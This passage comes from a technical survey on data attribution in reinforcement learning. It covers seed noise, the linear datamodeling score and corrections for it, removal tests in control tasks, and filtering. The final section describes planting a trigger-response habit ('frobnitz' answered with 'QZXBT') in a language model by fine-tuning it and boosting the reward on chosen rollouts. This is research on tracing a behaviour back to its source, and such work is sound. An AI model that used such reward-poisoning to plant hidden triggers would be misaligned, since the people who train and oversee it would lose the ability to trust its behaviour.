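The experimenter therefore also needs placebo runs with a tiny, irrelevant change, such as altering the last digit of one weight or summing the gradient in a different order. The spread of the resulting differences, measured over many seeds, is the noise floor. In the Countdown experiment, two runs that differed only in rounding would typically differ by about 0.36 in admission rate. If removing a rollout changed the rate by 0.3 in a single pair of runs, that would be no evidence that the rollout's content mattered. With that much noise, detecting an average effect of 0.05 would take about 400 pairs.

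A placebo the size of a rounding error can understate the noise if the runs have not had time to drift fully apart, because removing training data shifts the weights more. A second placebo should match the size of that shift. Kwok and colleagues found that networks tolerated random changes better than changes in the direction of a training step, so the gradient of an unrelated batch, scaled to that size, makes a better placebo than random noise. Adding it in half of the runs and subtracting it in the other half should cancel most of its average effect.

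The study should also report the correlation between paired runs and the spread of their differences at several horizons, such as after 1, 3, 10 and 30 rounds. A single end-of-training figure would not show when coupling stopped helping. The spread between unpaired runs may also grow during training. In the Countdown runs, that spread rose from 0.061 at step 15 to 0.185 at step 300. If the correlation fell from 0.9 to zero over those steps, the number of pairs needed to detect an effect of a given size would grow about 92-fold. A shorter horizon therefore takes much less compute, but it may miss effects that take many rounds to build up.

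Estimating the correlation takes a fair number of pairs. With 20 pairs and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77.

### What determinism cannot fix

A deterministic program gives the same result every time it runs with the same random draws. Repeating one pair of runs a hundred times therefore provides only one observation of the average effect, because a different seed could reverse the sign of the measured effect.

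In the Countdown experiment, repeating a run with the same settings reproduced it exactly, but changing how the program grouped its additions shifted the admission rate by up to 0.66. An investigator who tested only one grouping could wrongly conclude that the result would hold under others.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) found similar behaviour in a different setting, where a language model's output repeatedly became its next input. Repeated runs were identical when the shapes of the matrix calculations were fixed, but tiny differences introduced on purpose still grew wherever the system was chaotic. Batch-invariant kernels remove one source of small differences but don't change how fast the others grow.

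Removing a rollout is a small difference of this kind. With exact arithmetic, any change in the final model must result from the removal under those draws, but it could come either from losing what the model would have learned from the rollout or from a chance token flip that almost any other small change could have caused. To separate the two, the experimenter has to compare removals with placebos over many seeds.

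## Scoring predictions over many removed subsets

Comparing removals with placebos can establish the effect of one rollout, but an attribution method scores every rollout, and checking each score this way would take too many runs. An experimenter can instead test the method as a whole by removing many different sets of rollouts, retraining after each removal, and checking whether the scores predicted how the results would differ. The usual measure of how well the scores predict these differences is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

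### The linear datamodeling score

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) proposed this idea in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear function that predicts a classifier's output from which images it was trained on. The function adds up one weight for each of those training images and ignores what the images contain. Even so, its predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of classifiers trained on them. An experiment of this size was possible because each classifier took only 17 seconds to train.

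Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this idea into a test for any attribution method. The experimenter draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, all the same size, and trains a model on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the items in it, and the LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions $g$ and the measured readouts $f$:

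$$g(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i,\qquad \mathrm{LDS}=\rho\big(\{g(S_1),\dots,g(S_M)\},\;\{f(S_1),\dots,f(S_M)\}\big)$$

A rank correlation (Spearman's) is 1 if both lists put the subsets in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Suppose a method scores six rollouts for their effect, in percentage points, on the rate of a habit: A +5, B +3, C +1, D 0, E −2 and F −4. The experimenter trains on five subsets of three rollouts each.

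| Rollouts kept | Sum of scores | Measured rate | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 8 | 62% | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, E | 4 | 66% | 2 | 1 |
| B, D, E | 1 | 51% | 3 | 4 |
| B, C, F | 0 | 55% | 4 | 3 |
| C, E, F | −5 | 40% | 5 | 5 |

Four of the ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS is $1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\,(5^2-1)}=0.8$. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 would score at least 0.8, so random guessing would do as well about once in 15 tries.

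The LDS doesn't measure whether the scores are the right size. The predictions here span 13 percentage points and the measured rates span 26, so the scores understate the effects by about half, but this doesn't lower the LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of older methods before plotting them against actual losses, while their own method's predictions were already on the right scale.

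The LDS also can't show which rollouts are harmful. Adding 5 to every score makes the scores of E and F positive, but it raises every sum by 15 and so leaves the ranking unchanged. A high LDS is therefore no evidence that dropping the rollouts with negative scores will help.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough to measure the LDS. But they average it over many test examples, each with its own scores and readout, and use the same trained models for all of them. A reinforcement learning study may have a single readout, such as average return. With 100 subsets and one readout, the standard error is about 0.1, so a measured LDS of 0.2 is barely distinguishable from zero.

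### Running the test on a reinforcement learning run

For online reinforcement learning, the procedure becomes:

1. Choose a starting round and a window of rounds to follow. Save the model, the optimizer state and the starting round's rollouts.
2. Score each of these rollouts for its effect on the readout at the end of the window.
3. Draw $M$ random subsets of the rollouts, each keeping the same fraction.
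4. For each subset, restore the saved state, update the policy on the kept rollouts, and let the edited policy collect its own rollouts for the rest of the window. Repeat this with $R$ seeds.
5. Average the readout over the seeds for each subset.
6. Add up the scores in each subset and compute the rank correlation.

The test in which Liu and colleagues removed 4,096 records at a time was of this kind. With 100 sets and 32 retrainings per set, one LDS required 3,200 short runs, and they averaged the results over three seeds. They summed the scores of the removed records instead of the kept ones, which makes no difference when all the sets are the same size, because the two sums add up to the same total. They also used a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty on changes in the policy, because clipping makes the training objective change abruptly at the edge of the band. Gradient-based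 scores may do worse with ordinary PPO.

Each subset determines the data for the starting round only, because the edited policy collects the data for later rounds. A rollout from round 4 of the original run may have no counterpart in the edited run, in which case the experimenter can't remove it. To test scores from a whole run, the experimenter therefore has to repeat the procedure from several starting rounds. Fixed-buffer replay allows subsets that span many rounds, but the LDS then measures how well the scores predict the replay effect. The experimenter could also remove prompts, which exist before the run starts, but this would test the value of a prompt rather than the value of any particular response to it.

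The divisor used to average the gradient matters more when half a round is removed than it does for a single removal. Dividing by the full batch size roughly halves the average gradient, while dividing by the number of kept rollouts restores its usual size. This choice affects all subsets similarly, so it should have little effect on their ranking, but it changes how far the policy moves.

### When effects don't add up

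A method can do well on the LDS only if the effects of separate rollouts roughly add up, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. GRPO can break this assumption in the very first update. Suppose the experimenter keeps a random two of the four answers in a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 and recomputes the advantages. Four of the six pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, which get advantages of +1 and −1. The other two pairs have equal rewards, so their advantages are zero and they add nothing to the update. A right answer therefore contributes either a lot or nothing depending on which other answer is kept, and no single score can describe both cases.

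Changing the algorithm may not help. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compares GRPO with RLOO, an older method that leaves an answer's own reward out of the group average and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the same group, each right answer has an RLOO advantage of 0.67, which is its reward minus the average of the other three. Deleting one right answer raises the other's advantage to 1, so an answer's advantage still depends on the other answers in its group.

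A better solution is to keep or remove whole groups and predict each group's effect by summing its scores. The experimenter can also give individual answers zero weight without recomputing the advantages. The answers' contributions then add up exactly for a single plain gradient step, although their effects may still interact in later updates.

Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no additive method can predict the results well unless training responds smoothly to the weight of each example. Token flips generally prevent a smooth response in resampled retraining with fixed random draws. A low LDS may therefore result from how training works, and a better attribution method might not raise it much.

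An experimenter can check this by fitting a linear function directly to the retraining results, as in *Datamodels*, and testing it on new subsets. If even the fitted function predicts poorly, the effects either don't add up or are too small to distinguish from the noise. Park and colleagues warn that an accurate fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of runs for supervised data sets with tens of thousands of examples. A GRPO round with 64 groups has only 64 weights to fit, so several hundred runs might be enough if the noise is moderate.

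### How seed noise lowers the score

Even a perfect method gets a low LDS when the measured readouts are noisy. Vary and colleagues show by how much. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance, across subsets, of the readout's true average over seeds, and let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance between seeds for a given subset. Averaging over $R$ independent seeds leaves noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. This noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the readout. It does raise the readout's variance from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

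$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise-to-signal ratio. The formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but rank correlations shrink in much the same way. With the ratios that Vary and colleagues measured for random halves of the data, the share of the true correlation that remains is:

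| Model | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 48% | 61% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| BERT | 0.19 | 92% | 96% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Testing more subsets doesn't remove this bias. With one seed per subset, a perfect predictor for the image classifier would have a correlation of 0.48 however many subsets the experimenter tested. LDS values from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies have similar numbers of seeds and similar noise-to-signal ratios. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports using between 5 and 100 seeds per subset, depending on the task, and finding that more seeds raised the LDS of several methods.

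The scores can be noisy too, because they depend on which trained model supplied the gradients. In supervised learning, researchers often average scores over several models, and Vary and colleagues can predict the benefit of a large ensemble from as few as two members. Averaging over models is harder with rollouts, because a run with a different seed produces different rollouts. An experimenter can still average over randomness in the score calculation, such as the random projections that some methods use to compress gradients.

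### Removing half the data or one item

Bae and colleagues computed the LDS for subsets of many sizes. The ranking of the methods usually stayed the same, but every method's score fell sharply when each subset left out only one training example.

Noise alone could produce such a fall. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, where seed noise is about 200 times the estimated effect of one image, switching from halves to single images would raise $\lambda$ from 3.43 to about 43,000. Even with 20 seeds per removal, only about 2% of the true correlation would remain, so this test could not show that the scores were as accurate for single images as for halves, even if they were. For a round of 256 rollouts, switching from halves to single rollouts would raise $\lambda$ by a smaller factor of 64, a quarter of the number of rollouts, if the rollouts' effects are additive.

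A good LDS on halves is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate for single rollouts, because errors in individual scores can cancel in a large sum. Scores may also work for single rollouts but fail for halves, since removing half a round moves the policy much further from the original run than removing one rollout does, and approximations based on small changes may not hold that far away.

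Removing smaller subsets comes closer to measuring the effect of one rollout, but the signal is weaker. Removing 1% of the data, as Ilyas and Engstrom did, would raise $\lambda$ for the CIFAR-10 classifier to about 87, so with one independent seed the measured correlation would be only 11% of the true one. They could remove so little because they fixed the random draws. A study with independent seeds could test two subset sizes, such as half and a tenth of a round, and check whether the LDS stays the same after correcting for noise.

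### Correcting for noise

Vary and colleagues' correction estimates the noise from the differences between seeds and subtracts it:

1. Train at least two models with different seeds on each subset. Record the average readout and the variance between seeds.
2. Average the between-seed variances over all the subsets. This estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
3. Compute the variance of the subset averages and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. This estimates $\sigma_F^2$, the variance due to the data.
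4. Divide the covariance between predictions and subset averages by the standard deviation of the predictions and by $\sigma_F$.
5. Limit the result to the range from −1 to 1. If the estimate of $\sigma_F^2$ is zero or negative, return 0.

Suppose an experiment with two seeds per subset finds a correlation of 0.25. The subset averages have a variance of 0.006, and the variance between seeds within a subset averages 0.008. Subtracting 0.008/2 from 0.006 leaves 0.002 as the variance due to which data was removed, so the corrected correlation is $0.25\times\sqrt{0.006/0.002}\approx 0.43$.

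Vary and colleagues convert this to a rank correlation using a formula for normally distributed data, $\rho_{\text{rank}}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$, which gives 0.42 here. Across 220 combinations of data set, attribution method and numbers of seeds and models, the observed difference between the ordinary and rank correlations was within 0.006 of the difference predicted for normal data. Behaviour rates in reinforcement learning can bunch near 0 or 1, so the conversion may be less accurate for them, and the study should report the ordinary correlation too.

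The correction becomes unstable when noise makes up most of the variance, because it then depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance, which limits the correction to a factor of two. That limit takes effect when $\lambda/R$ is greater than 3, so the correction can't make a test of single removals reliable with only a few seeds.

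Testing too few subsets also biases the rank correlation towards zero. The correction uses Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\rho_{\text{rank}}-3\tau}{M-2}$$

In the example with six rollouts, 8 of the 10 pairs are in the right order, so $\tau=0.6$ and the corrected value is $(6\times0.8-3\times0.6)/3=1.0$, even though the scores didn't predict the order perfectly. The corrected value is right on average over many experiments, but it can be far off in any one of them. The formula also assumes that no two subsets have the same readout, which is unlikely to hold for a behaviour rate measured on 20 probes.

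On CIFAR-10, this correction made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96, judged against results from 300 subsets. But Vary and colleagues averaged over 2,000 test images, which removed much of the random error and left bias as the main problem. With a single readout and a true rank correlation of 0.4, the correction makes little difference, because the bias at 32 subsets is only about 0.01 while the random error is about 0.15. An experimenter studying a language model could get some of the benefit of averaging by treating the log-probability of the behaviour on each of many prompts as a separate readout with its own scores.

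### More subsets or more seeds

An experimenter with $N$ runs has to divide them between subsets and seeds. More seeds per subset reduce the bias due to noise but leave fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. Vary and colleagues prove that, without a correction, the best split gives an error that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, such as two, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many runs with the correction and 1,000 times as many without it.

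The table shows the effect of these choices with 1,000 runs, one readout, a true correlation of 0.5 and $\lambda=3.43$. The figures are approximations from standard formulas for normally distributed data.

| Design | Average result | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subsets, 1 seed each | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 200 subsets, 5 seeds each | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 100 subsets, 10 seeds each | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
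| 50 subsets, 20 seeds each | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 500 subsets, 2 seeds each, corrected | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The design with one seed per subset is the most misleading, because its small random error makes a badly biased result look precise.

Vary and colleagues tested the correction on 12,000 trained image classifiers and 8,000 models each for BERT and GPT-2. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds left much less bias than averaging over 20 seeds without a correction. They also used two seeds per subset to estimate the LDS that five seeds would give, so that the results would be comparable with published ones. This took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs than using five seeds, and 2.3 to 3.3 times fewer for GPT-2.

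Nobody appears to have published these corrections for an online reinforcement learning test. The noise formula doesn't depend on how the training works, so it should carry over if the seeds are independent. The formula also covers evaluation error, as part of the noise, if each trained model has its own random evaluation draws.

### Sharing seeds across subsets

Vary and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment used the same 20 seeds for every subset, while the other two used a separate seed for every run. When subsets share a seed, part of its effect is the same for all of them. For example, a lucky order of prompts might raise every subset's score by five points. This shared increase doesn't change the subsets' ranking, so it can't lower the LDS.

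In this design, each seed's own average over all the subsets needs to be subtracted before the noise correction, as Vary and colleagues do. Suppose seed 1 gives habit rates of 60%, 50% and 40% for three subsets, and seed 2 gives 80%, 70% and 60%. Both seeds rank the subsets identically, but the variance between seeds is 200 for each subset (in squared percentage points), and the averages of 70%, 60% and 50% have a variance of 100. Without the extra step, the correction would subtract 200/2 from 100, which leaves 0, and the procedure would return an LDS of 0. Subtracting each seed's average first leaves +10, 0 and −10 for both seeds, so the estimated noise is zero.

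In reinforcement learning, how much a shared seed helps depends on how long the runs stay correlated. If the noise in runs on different subsets has correlation $r$, sharing the seed reduces the effective noise-to-signal ratio from $\lambda$ to $(1-r)\lambda$. With $r=0.9$, a ratio of 3.43 falls to 0.34, and the correlation measured with one seed is 86% of the true correlation instead of 48%. However, two random halves of a round produce very different updates, so these runs may lose their correlation sooner than runs that differ by one rollout.

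However, subsets that share a seed are not independent observations. Suppose a rollout causes a habit under one seed but wouldn't under most others. About half the subsets contain that rollout, and all of those subsets show the habit. Adding more subsets makes the result more precise only for that seed. A study of average effects therefore needs several seeds, and should compute its confidence intervals by resampling both seeds and subsets. Treating all the subsets as independent would probably make the intervals too narrow.

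### Other ways to score the predictions

The LDS is one of several ways to compare attribution scores with retraining results. Leave-one-out (LOO) correlation compares the predicted and measured effects of single removals. Top-$k$ removal removes the $k$ highest-scoring rollouts together and compares the result with the result of removing a control set of the same size. Sign agreement is the share of removals for which the score correctly predicts whether the readout will rise or fall.

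| Measure | What a high value shows | What it leaves open | Other reasons for a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO correlation | Scores track the effects of single removals | Whether the effects of several removals add up | Seed noise |
| LDS | Summed scores predict which large sets matter | Whether the top-scoring rollout matters, and whether signs and sizes are right | Seed noise, too few subsets, effects that don't add up |
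| Top-k removal | The chosen set matters more than the control set | Which members of the set matter | Near copies that remain in the data, a habit that is already very strong |
| Sign agreement | Scores separate helpful rollouts from harmful ones | Whether sizes are right | Seed noise, effects close to zero |

LOO correlation most directly measures the effect of one rollout, but it is also the most affected by noise. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, compared it with the LDS on 5,000 images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, whose solution barely depends on the seed, every method did better than chance on both measures. For a small neural network, no method worked on LOO correlation, but some still had a positive LDS. Deng and colleagues trained only one model for each omitted image, so retraining noise may explain much of the failure.

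The LDS can mislead when the aim is to find a single culprit. Suppose one rollout in a round of 256 has an effect of 5, and the other 255 have effects of +1 or −1 in about equal numbers. The culprit accounts for about 9% of the variance between random halves. Even without noise, a method that scores the culprit correctly and gives every other rollout zero would have a correlation of only 0.30, while one that scores the other 255 correctly and gives the culprit zero would reach 0.95. Removing only the top-scoring rollout would distinguish the two methods, given enough seeds to detect the effect.

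Top-k removal is therefore a better test for an investigator who wants to know where a habit came from. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues found that, for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images, chosen for that test image, was enough to make the classifier get it wrong. Top-k removal and the LDS can also rank methods differently. On CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues' method was the best at finding images whose removal caused mistakes, even though it did not have the highest LDS.

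A method may pass a top-k test even if its scores have the wrong sizes. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the approximations in TRAK, Park and colleagues' attribution method. Treating the model as linear introduces a substantial error, but the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients with too few random projections can destroy this separation. The proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't directly cover large language models.

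The main drawback of top-k removal is that each method and readout needs its own retraining runs. Bae and colleagues' design required up to 1,800 runs per method for 100 test examples. The runs for an LDS don't depend on the scores, so the same runs can be used to test every method, including ones invented later. For the control set in their top-k test, Bae and colleagues used random training examples from the same class as the test example. For rollouts, a fair control set should have similar rewards, lengths and gradient sizes, since Nautiyal found that gradient size alone could be mistaken for attribution. For the same reason, a useful baseline for the LDS is to replace every score with the rollout's reward or gradient size.

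Sign agreement is the natural measure for a filter that discards every rollout with a negative score, but its value depends on how often each sign occurs. If 80% of removals lower the return, a method that always predicts a fall scores 80%. Noise also brings sign agreement close to chance when the effects are small. Suppose each removal has a true effect of 0.01, up or down, the spread between runs is 0.30, and the experiment uses 16 independent runs with the rollout and 16 without. The measured effect then has the correct sign only 54% of the time, so even a method that predicted every true sign correctly would be expected to score 54%.

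## What removal tests found in control tasks

Few studies of reinforcement learning have checked attribution scores by retraining. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes leave-one-out retraining as usually "computationally prohibitive" for agents that learn from a store of past experience. It is more practical in small control tasks, where one round of training takes seconds. Liu and colleagues used such tasks for three kinds of test: removing large sets of records, removing single records, and removing single records while replaying the old rollouts.

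### Removing thousands of records at once

The tests on large sets used Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Liu and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 4,096 records and, for each set, averaged the change in a validation loss over 32 two-round retrainings with resampled rollouts. They computed the LDS for random scores, TracIn and two versions of RL-IF, one with only the optimization effect and one with both the optimization and sampling effects.

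| Score | LDS in Ant | LDS in HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

The ± values are standard errors over three seeds. With 100 sets and three seeds, scores unrelated to the real effects would usually give an average LDS within about 0.06 of zero. RL-IF's results are more than three times that far from zero on both robots, which is good evidence that its scores are related to the real effects. TracIn's result is indistinguishable from chance in Ant and moderately above chance in HalfCheetah.

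The evidence that RL-IF beats TracIn is weaker. In Ant the gap is 0.137, but TracIn's LDS varied widely between seeds. Even if the two methods' scores were perfectly correlated across seeds, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.07. With only three seeds, a difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and this one is about two. In HalfCheetah the gap is 0.080, or 1.8 standard errors if the two methods' errors are independent. Differences computed within each seed might be more precise, since both methods can be tested on the same retraining runs, but Liu and colleagues do not report them. RL-IF scored higher on both robots, so it is probably the better method, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

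All the correlations are also low. The ordinary correlations for full RL-IF are 0.180 in Ant and 0.267 in HalfCheetah, so the scores account for about 3% and 7% of the variance in the measured effects. Seed noise could explain part of this, but averaging over 32 runs should have removed much of that noise. For noise alone to have lowered a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.18, the noise-to-signal ratio would have to be about 215, compared with 3.43 for the noisiest model that Vary and colleagues measured. A ratio that high is possible. The 32 results for each set would be enough to estimate it, but Liu and colleagues don't report it. The other likely causes are errors in RL-IF's approximations and effects that aren't additive across thousands of records.

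It is also unclear how large a change each removal made. In the filtering experiments on these robots, one round collects 4,096 records, so a random set of that size can't be only part of one round. It could be half of the combined records from both rounds, or about 5% of the 81,920 appearances that records make during 20 passes over one round, but Liu and colleagues do not specify which.

They describe the 32 retrainings as independent, average them to reduce noise, and don't mention sharing random draws. Sharing might have worked well here, because coupled runs have little time to diverge in two rounds and motor commands are easier to couple than tokens. If sharing made the noise in different runs correlate at 0.9, four shared seeds per set would reduce the noise slightly more than 32 independent ones. That would save considerable time, since 9,600 two-round retrainings of Ant take about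 100 hours on one machine at the speed Liu and colleagues report for ordinary training.

Adding the sampling term made almost no difference on either robot. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sampling effect contributes only marginally, but the test supports a narrower conclusion. The changed policy collected new data only once, in the second round, whereas a full training run on either robot has 500 rounds. The comparison also shows only that the estimated term didn't help. The real effect could be larger and account for some of the variance that neither version of RL-IF predicts.

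### Removing single records in FrozenLake

In FrozenLake, the ice-crossing game, Liu and colleagues tested single removals with 256 retraining runs, again over two rounds with resampled rollouts. The ordinary correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.54 ± 0.17 for TracIn, 0.46 ± 0.16 for RL-IF with only the optimization effect, and 0.69 ± 0.04 for full RL-IF.

These correlations are much higher than those for the two robots, and full RL-IF is clearly better than chance, but the results don't establish how the methods rank. Full RL-IF beat the version without the sampling term by 0.23, which would be less than two standard errors even if the errors were perfectly matched. If this test also used three seeds, that gap is well short of significance, and so is full RL-IF's lead over TracIn. RL-IF with only the optimization effect did slightly worse than TracIn, so these results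 provide no evidence that following a record through later updates helps unless the sampling term is included.

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for why the sampling term seems to help in FrozenLake but not in the robot tasks. For each task, they measured the step size, how sharply the loss curves in its steepest direction, and how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to its parameters. They then multiplied the step size by the sensitivity and divided by the curvature.

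| Measurement | FrozenLake | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Sensitivity | 2.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Curvature | 1.3 | 65 | 2,400 |
| Combined ratio | 0.0092 | 0.000018 | 0.0000005 |

The ratio is about 18,000 times larger in FrozenLake than in Ant. The idea behind the ratio is plausible. With a larger step, one record moves the policy further before it collects new data. When curvature is strong, later updates reshape the difference between the runs more, so the optimization effect is relatively larger.

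However, the ratio does not follow from the paper's theoretical bound on the sampling effect. When the steps are small, the curvature cancels out and the bound depends only on the step size, the sensitivity, the number of updates and the size of the gradients. The step size times the sensitivity is only about ten times larger in FrozenLake than in Ant. The bound also requires the product of the step size, the curvature and the number of updates per round to be below 1 in the first later round. In Ant, 20 passes over the data make this product at least 4.8, so the bound doesn't apply there.

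Rege's analysis also points to something the ratio leaves out. Each later round adds at most the product of three quantities to the gap between replay and resampling: how far the removal has shifted the learner, how strongly that shift changes the data it collects, and how much the final result depends on which data it gets. The last quantity may be large in FrozenLake, where the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, so one extra success in the second round could change the update substantially. In Ant, nearly every step gives some reward, so changing a few steps probably matters less. An experimenter could test this by giving FrozenLake more frequent rewards and checking whether the sampling term still helps.

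### Replaying the old rollouts

Liu and colleagues also removed single records, retrained on the original rollouts, and measured the effects over one to five rounds. They report that RL-IF's scores correlated highly with the measured effects and that the correlation fell only slowly over more rounds. TracIn also did well over one round but failed over more, as expected, because it ignores later updates.

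*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, the workshop paper that defined replay-LOO, likewise reports a strong correlation between its scores and retraining results. Its method scores records against rollouts from a later, better-performing policy and accounts for training dynamics with techniques developed for supervised learning. All four of the paper's authors also worked on RL-IF, so this is not an independent replication.

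Agreement should be better in replay than in the tests with resampling, partly because replay removes most of the noise. The policy samples no new actions and the environment makes no new random draws, so if the minibatch order is also fixed, a single retraining measures the effect exactly, apart from rounding. With resampling, even a perfect score would correlate imperfectly with an average over 32 or 256 noisy runs.

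The other reason is that replay removes the sampling effect, so the test measures only what TracIn and the optimization-only version of RL-IF try to predict. A high correlation is good evidence that RL-IF correctly follows a small change through five rounds with many updates each, which is an achievement. But it provides no evidence about how the removal would have changed later rollouts.

The published results do not show which of the two reasons matters more. One could test this directly by measuring the effects of removing the same records under replay and under resampling, averaging the resampled effects over enough seeds to make them precise, and correlating the two sets of effects without using any attribution score. A correlation near 1 would mean that replay is an adequate substitute for resampling in that task, and that the lower agreement under resampling comes mainly from noise.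 If the correlation were low, scores without a sampling term could not predict the resampled effects well, even if they predicted the replay effects accurately.

### Faster training as indirect evidence

Most of the evidence for attribution in online reinforcement learning comes from using attribution scores to filter data. If a policy learns faster when low-scoring rollouts are dropped, the scores must contain useful information. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, filtering each round by score cut the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67%, depending on the task. Dropping a similar share of records at random did worse than dropping none, so the benefit didn't come just from training on less data.

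Liu and colleagues built a filter called RINSE on the optimization-only version of RL-IF. RINSE trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records from those rounds, then returns to the starting policy and repeats the training without the most harmful records. Across six control tasks, it needed on average 42.8% fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. Scoring and retraining added 62% to 128% to the time per round, so RINSE was not always faster overall. It took about as long as ordinary training in Ant and 16% longer in FrozenLake.

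For language models, Shu and colleagues combined their filter with extra weight for high-scoring responses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised exact-match accuracy by 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points over ordinary PPO for the five models they tested. Their standard errors come from five runs of the trained model, so they apparently don't include the variation between training seeds.

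These gains are useful, but like the single-round test by Hu and colleagues, they show only that the discarded records were harmful on balance. Suppose a filter drops 400 records with effects of equal size, of which 220 are harmful and 180 helpful. If the effects are additive, dropping them improves the policy as much as removing 40 harmful records would, even though only 55% of the dropped records were harmful. An investigator who used the same scores to find the source of a behavior would often pick the wrong record.

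Of the two robots that had an LDS test, Ant gained far more from RINSE. Its best return rose from 734 with ordinary PPO to 1,643 with RINSE, while HalfCheetah's rose only from 1,317 to 1,470. Yet the LDS was slightly lower in Ant than in HalfCheetah. How much filtering helps seems to depend more on how much room there is for improvement than on how accurate the scores are.

The gain also depends on how the filter uses the scores. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Their filter dropped about half of the responses and cut total running time to roughly a quarter. When Liu and colleagues applied the same filter to the same model but set it to discard only 10%, the model learned only slightly faster than with ordinary training.

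Some of the improvement may come from parts of the procedure that have little to do with attribution. RINSE ends its window early if the average return falls, then goes back and repeats the updates. When Liu and colleagues used a fixed window instead, training in Ant became slow and erratic, so the stopping rule seems to account for a good part of the gain there. A useful control would keep the stopping rule and the repeated training but remove records at random. Liu and colleagues compare RINSE with random filtering at the same discard ratio, but do not say whether that baseline also repeats its updates. The human-preferred solutions that Shu and colleagues use for scoring also give their filter information that an ordinary PPO update doesn't use.

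The scores may also work by detecting errors rather than by predicting removal effects. Hu and colleagues examined the lowest-scoring records in FrozenLake and estimated each action's true advantage by playing many episodes from that point onward. Many of these records had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, so training rewarded a bad move or punished a good one. Dropping such records should help, and a score can identify them without accurately predicting each one's effect on the final policy.

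The filter may also work partly by making the updates larger. Each record's score is essentially the dot product between its own gradient and the batch's average gradient. Dropping records with negative scores removes the gradients that point against the average, so the update moves further in the average's direction. A larger step size might have a similar effect. Random filtering doesn't test this explanation, because it leaves the average gradient about the same. A better control would be ordinary PPO with its step size adjusted to match the size of the filtered updates.

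## What a planted behaviour revealed in a language model

In the control tasks, nobody knew in advance which records were responsible for what the policy learned. An experimenter can plant a known cause by rewarding a habit the model would not otherwise acquire and listing the rollouts that earned the reward, then check whether an attribution method finds them. Nautiyal did this in the planted-behaviour study and released the code as BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for testing attribution methods.

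### Planting the habit

The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the planted habit was to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy sometimes gives, so Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on ten examples of the habit. Nautiyal then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps, each with four prompts and four answers per prompt. During the first 200 of these steps, the program picked half of the answers at random and added 8 to the reward of every picked answer that contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find these boosted answers.

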